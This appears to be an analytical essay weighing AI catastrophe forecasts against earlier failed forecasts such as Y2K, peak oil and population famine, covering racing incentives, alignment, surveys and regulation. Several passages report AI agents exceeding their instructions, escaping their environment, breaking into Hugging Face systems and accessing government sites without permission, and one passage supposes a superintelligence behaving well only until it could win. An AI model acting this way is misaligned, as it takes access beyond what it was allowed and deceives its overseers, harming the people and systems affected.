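Forecasts based on very similar past cases can still be wrong. When a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers in New Jersey in 1976, every new strain that American health officials knew of had caused a major epidemic. They vaccinated about 40 million people before stopping the campaign over a possible link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials never properly discussed that option.

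### A different lesson from Y2K

In *New Initials, Old Issues*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) uses Y2K to ask how people come to depend on fragile systems without noticing. He does not think it can reveal whether AI will end the world. American technical standards of 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years, and programmers kept using two digits long after memory became cheap. By the 1990s, computers ran so much of the electricity, telephone and banking systems that the shortcut could affect people who had never touched a computer.

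Loeb sees AI entering banking, telecommunications and the oil and gas industry in the same way, often to save money. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot may still depend on a bank that uses AI to run its operations. He worries that talk of extinction distracts people from such dangers, though he offers little evidence that it does. Some precautions would help with both extinction and these dangers, such as listing computer systems, as organisations did for Y2K. A hospital that lists where it relies on AI, and keeps staff who can do the work without it, would be safer whether an AI system makes an ordinary mistake or does something much worse.

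### What the history can settle

These failed forecasts justify starting with a lower estimate of AI risk than the number and sincerity of worried people might suggest. They also show where forecasts about AI could go wrong. Ehrlich did not allow for what plant breeders and farmers would do, so a forecast of disaster from AI should explain what companies and governments will do when systems start causing serious harm, and why that won't be enough. Y2K pessimists were too quick to conclude that faulty programs would make society fail, and it would be a similar leap to conclude that AI will take over the world because a system deceives its testers. Peak oil forecasts depended on the total amount of recoverable oil, which forecasters could not measure. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research, which is also hard to measure.

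An argument with such a gap is incomplete, but its conclusion may still be true. The evidence against the earlier forecasts came from wheat harvests, computers that kept working through 1999, and shale wells, not from the failure of still earlier forecasts. For AI, the corresponding evidence would have to come from how the systems behave and whether people can reliably control them as they become more capable.

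## How AI safety differs in structure from the earlier movements

Many people who worry about AI accept that the earlier forecasts failed but say that theirs is different. Farmers, programmers and drillers solved the earlier problems, but people worried about AI see nobody in a similar position to solve this one. They add that people who build AI, and some governments, now share the concern. Such a difference is relevant to whether the warning is true if it changes the chance of disaster or how much to trust the people predicting it. Otherwise, it only helps explain how the movement behaves.

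| Claimed difference | Population | Y2K | Peak oil | AI risk | Bears on truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress creates the danger | No, it raised harvests | Partly: computers caused the fault, and software tools helped repair it | No, it raised oil output | Yes, though it may also supply defences | Yes |
| No price rise brings relief | Food prices rewarded farmers | Owners had their own reasons to repair | High prices paid for shale drilling | Competition rewards speed | Yes |
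| No known repair and no date | Known remedies, loose dates | Known repair, fixed date | Disputed remedies and dates | Neither | Repair yes, date no |
| Evidence arrives early | Harvests, birth rates | Clock tests, 1999 accounts | Output figures | Tests, incidents | Yes, but hardly a difference |
| Those who warn build the feared thing and profit | No | Partly: programmers made the fault, and consultants sold repairs | Some came from the oil industry | Yes, some of them | Only on whom to trust |
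| Experts and governments back the warning | Strong state backing, divided experts | Strong for repairs, weak for collapse | Weak | Growing but divided | Experts somewhat, governments little |
| Private stores and land do not help | Few American activists relied on them | Useful in a short breakdown | Useful in a shortage | Little use against a takeover | No |

### Progress as the source of the danger

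Short-stalked wheat and horizontal drilling increased supplies of food and oil, which people had feared would run out, but progress in AI produces more of the technology that people fear. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Their median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI in 2030 was still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it could by then match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks. A wheat breeder in 1968 would have said that faster progress made famine less likely.

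Nobody has seen such a catastrophe, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. But optimists and pessimists in the survey agreed on the direction, because faster progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt.

Y2K is a partial precedent. Computers caused that problem, and automated tools then made it much cheaper to repair. AI could similarly help with defence. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, points to tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. But they have to repair every copy of a flawed program, because an attacker can exploit any copy they missed.

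Because of this difference, the most common reason the earlier forecasts failed does not apply to AI. The AI forecast could still be wrong, since progress may help defenders more than it adds to the danger.

### Competition without a price brake

When oil became expensive, drillers could make money by finding more of it, even if they didn't care about preventing a collapse. But an AI company makes money by moving faster than its rivals, and most of the damage from a disaster would fall on people outside the company.

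An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose two companies are racing, and the chance of disaster is 10% if both continue, 7% if one pauses and 4% if both pause. Pausing costs a company $50 billion, and avoiding the disaster is worth $1,000 billion to it. Whatever the rival does, pausing cuts the risk by three percentage points, which is worth only $30 billion to the company that pauses, so both continue. If they could make a binding agreement to pause, each would get a $60 billion benefit for the same $50 billion cost.

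People in the industry describe their position similarly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace earlier that year but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. An expert quoted by CNA (2026), a Singapore news channel, thought such a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the US Treasury's position that America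 can't pause because China won't.

The argument that nothing will slow the AI race resembles one that population activists made about families. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that parents enjoyed the benefits of each extra child while everyone shared the costs, so appeals to conscience would fail. Birth rates then fell in most countries, including many that used no compulsion, because parents had their own reasons for wanting fewer children. Anyone who makes the argument about AI therefore has to consider the companies' own reasons for slowing down.

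AI companies have some commercial incentive to make their systems safe, since a company whose systems break into other people's computers may lose customers and face lawsuits. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after its agents exceeded their instructions, and then delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that fell short of its safety standard. The training pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

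The September pause lasted only from the 20th until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A month before the pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. The evidence so far is that companies will slow or pause work on their own for a problem they have seen and think they can fix, but nobody knows whether they would do so for one that might take years to fix.

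### No known repair

Y2K programmers knew what a correct program should do, and they could test theirs by setting a computer's clock forward. AI companies have no comparable fix for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that no laboratory has solved it well enough, according to Axios. Companies also can't test how a future system will behave before it exists.

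In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities can bring unexpected behaviour.

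Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Against doom and pause AI*, segyges quotes one who thinks ordinary research has a good chance of solving alignment for systems like today's within the next ten years. Ten years would be soon enough if AI advances slowly, but *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers in 2027.

Stopping development would avoid the need for a technical repair, but it would be hard to enforce. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). His objection would be stronger if advanced training needed only a few machines in an office, which are much harder for inspectors to find than a data centre that uses as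 much electricity as a town.

The lack of a known fix makes the warning about AI more credible, because a danger nobody knows how to remove is more likely to remain. The lack of a date doesn't add to its credibility. Population and peak oil activists had no single deadline either, and that mainly affected how their movements ended.

### What early evidence can test

Evidence about the earlier forecasts also appeared before their deadlines, in Indian harvests, companies' 1999 accounts and the output of Saudi oil fields. AI is therefore less unusual in this respect than people sometimes suggest. Its developers do have an advantage, because they can experiment on the systems they worry about.

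OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case from July. Staff had begun using a model trained to work on long tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. In other incidents that year, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and accessed government websites without permission.

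These incidents are evidence that capable systems will do things their makers did not intend, which is one step in the argument for disaster. The more sceptics also expected such incidents, the less the incidents support a prediction of disaster. Suppose people who predict disaster had given such incidents a 90% chance of happening by now, and people who regard AI as ordinary faulty software had given them 60%. The incidents would then multiply the odds of disaster by 1.5, raising a 10% estimate to about 14%.

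Counting incidents can also mislead. OpenAI points out that a persistent model has more chances to do something unwanted. If each step carries a 0.1% risk, a task of 100 steps has about a 10% chance of going wrong at least once, and one of 2,000 steps has about an 86% chance. A company could therefore see many more incidents even if its models were no worse at each step. The extra incidents would still do harm, but the rate per step is a better sign of whether alignment is improving. It would also help to know whether a fix for one model works on the next.

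The expected acceleration of AI research can be tested too, and the evidence conflicts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, and METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The October report counts against the idea that every leading laboratory is already accelerating rapidly. But it is weak evidence about 2027, which depends mainly on whether AI can take over the work that people still do.

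*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no theory that data could refute. Some people who expect disaster say that good behaviour in today's systems is weak evidence about a superintelligent one, which might behave well only until it could win. If so, bad behaviour today is weak evidence too. Anyone who cites the incidents of 2026 in support of the warning has to accept that several years of falling failure rates would count against it.

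### Building what they fear

In the earlier movements, few of the people who gave the warnings were also creating the danger. Y2K came closest, because programmers had made the fault and consultants charged to fix it. But the consultants earned money by reducing the danger, whereas an AI company earns more by building more powerful systems. Several peak oil forecasters had spent their careers in the oil industry, but predicting a shortage did little to help sell oil.

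The technology writer Paris Marx thinks stories of an AI apocalypse serve to make AI companies' products sound powerful. Wennerberg, who quotes Marx, disagrees, and some of the people giving the warning have made sacrifices to do so. Common Dreams reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic to accuse the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Attack Surface, a newsletter whose author interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, accepts that companies have every incentive to exaggerate but concludes that self-improving AI can no longer be safely dismissed as hype. The profit motive is a good reason to want evidence from outside the companies, but it doesn't show that the warning is false, just as consultants' fees didn't show that the Y2K fault was imaginary.

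Recht made a different charge in November 2026, calling scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts". He argues that the forecasters take the plans of engineers, executives and investors, then expect people to be impressed when companies with trillions of dollars carry them out. On this view, engineers with enough money and authority can build what they design, so a correct forecast of AI progress shows that the forecaster was listening to the companies. It doesn't give anyone a reason to trust the prediction of doom.

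Some of the record supports him. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts have been more accurate about technology, which the companies control, than about politics, which they do not. Google DeepMind likewise attributed one model's above-trend results to more computing power and investment. But the companies' plans have not determined the dates. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and its speed in 2026 surprised the forecasters again.

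A well-funded plan to build the machine is also a reason to expect that it will be built, whereas nobody planned the famine that Ehrlich predicted. But the plans do not include the loss of control that people fear. Recht writes that technologists want a "machine god" that will kill people or keep them as pets, but OpenAI stopped training when its agents exceeded their instructions, which is hard to explain if it wants to lose control. In *AI 2027*, the disaster happens because the design fails, and calling the scenario a design document does not settle whether the design will fail.

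Recht's argument is more useful as a reminder that people are choosing to build these systems. A few companies and governments could decide to spend less, whereas no small group could have decided how many children the world had in 1968. The forecasters he criticises agree that the pace is a choice, and in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

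### Who backs the warning

Of the three earlier movements, only peak oil had less official support than AI safety. Its support came from a small group in Congress and some city task forces. Nixon and the World Bank backed slower population growth, and nearly every government eventually joined the Y2K effort.

Governments have begun to act on the warnings about AI. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the risk categories in California's law and the European Union's AI Act. In June the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under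 which countries would agree on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

These measures do not mean that governments expect extinction. California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage, although 64% of Americans in an October poll thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only 5% of the 350 foreign-policy experts surveyed by CFR, an American think tank, expected their countries' institutions to keep pace with AI. Even strong state support would be poor evidence that the forecasts are right. Governments gave population control far more money and force than they have given AI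 safety, and the famine forecast was wrong.

Expert opinion is better evidence, but the surveys seem to conflict. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a 2024 survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean estimate was 16.2%.

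These results are compatible, since someone may see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about criminals, who are already using AI. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Opinion may also have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, reported in November 2026, in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. This shows that concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, although researchers can support a slowdown without expecting disaster.

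AI safety also differs from Y2K in that many of the people closest to the work are giving the warning. The officials in charge of Y2K repairs were calmer than many outsiders, and they turned out to be right. The warning from AI insiders deserves some weight, though the 1,171 employees who signed were self-selected, and they warned of a real risk without giving a probability.

### Stores and land

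Y2K and peak oil believers could hope to survive by storing food or moving to the country. Population activists in America mostly expected famine abroad, so they had little reason to do either. In the passage of *AI 2027* that Wennerberg quotes, drones hunt down the people who survived in bunkers. The belief that hiding would not save them helps explain why people who fear AI tend to look for jobs in safety research or campaign for new laws instead of buying farms.

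Stocks of tinned food and bottled water, like those families bought for Y2K, could still help in a smaller disaster, such as a week without electricity. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.
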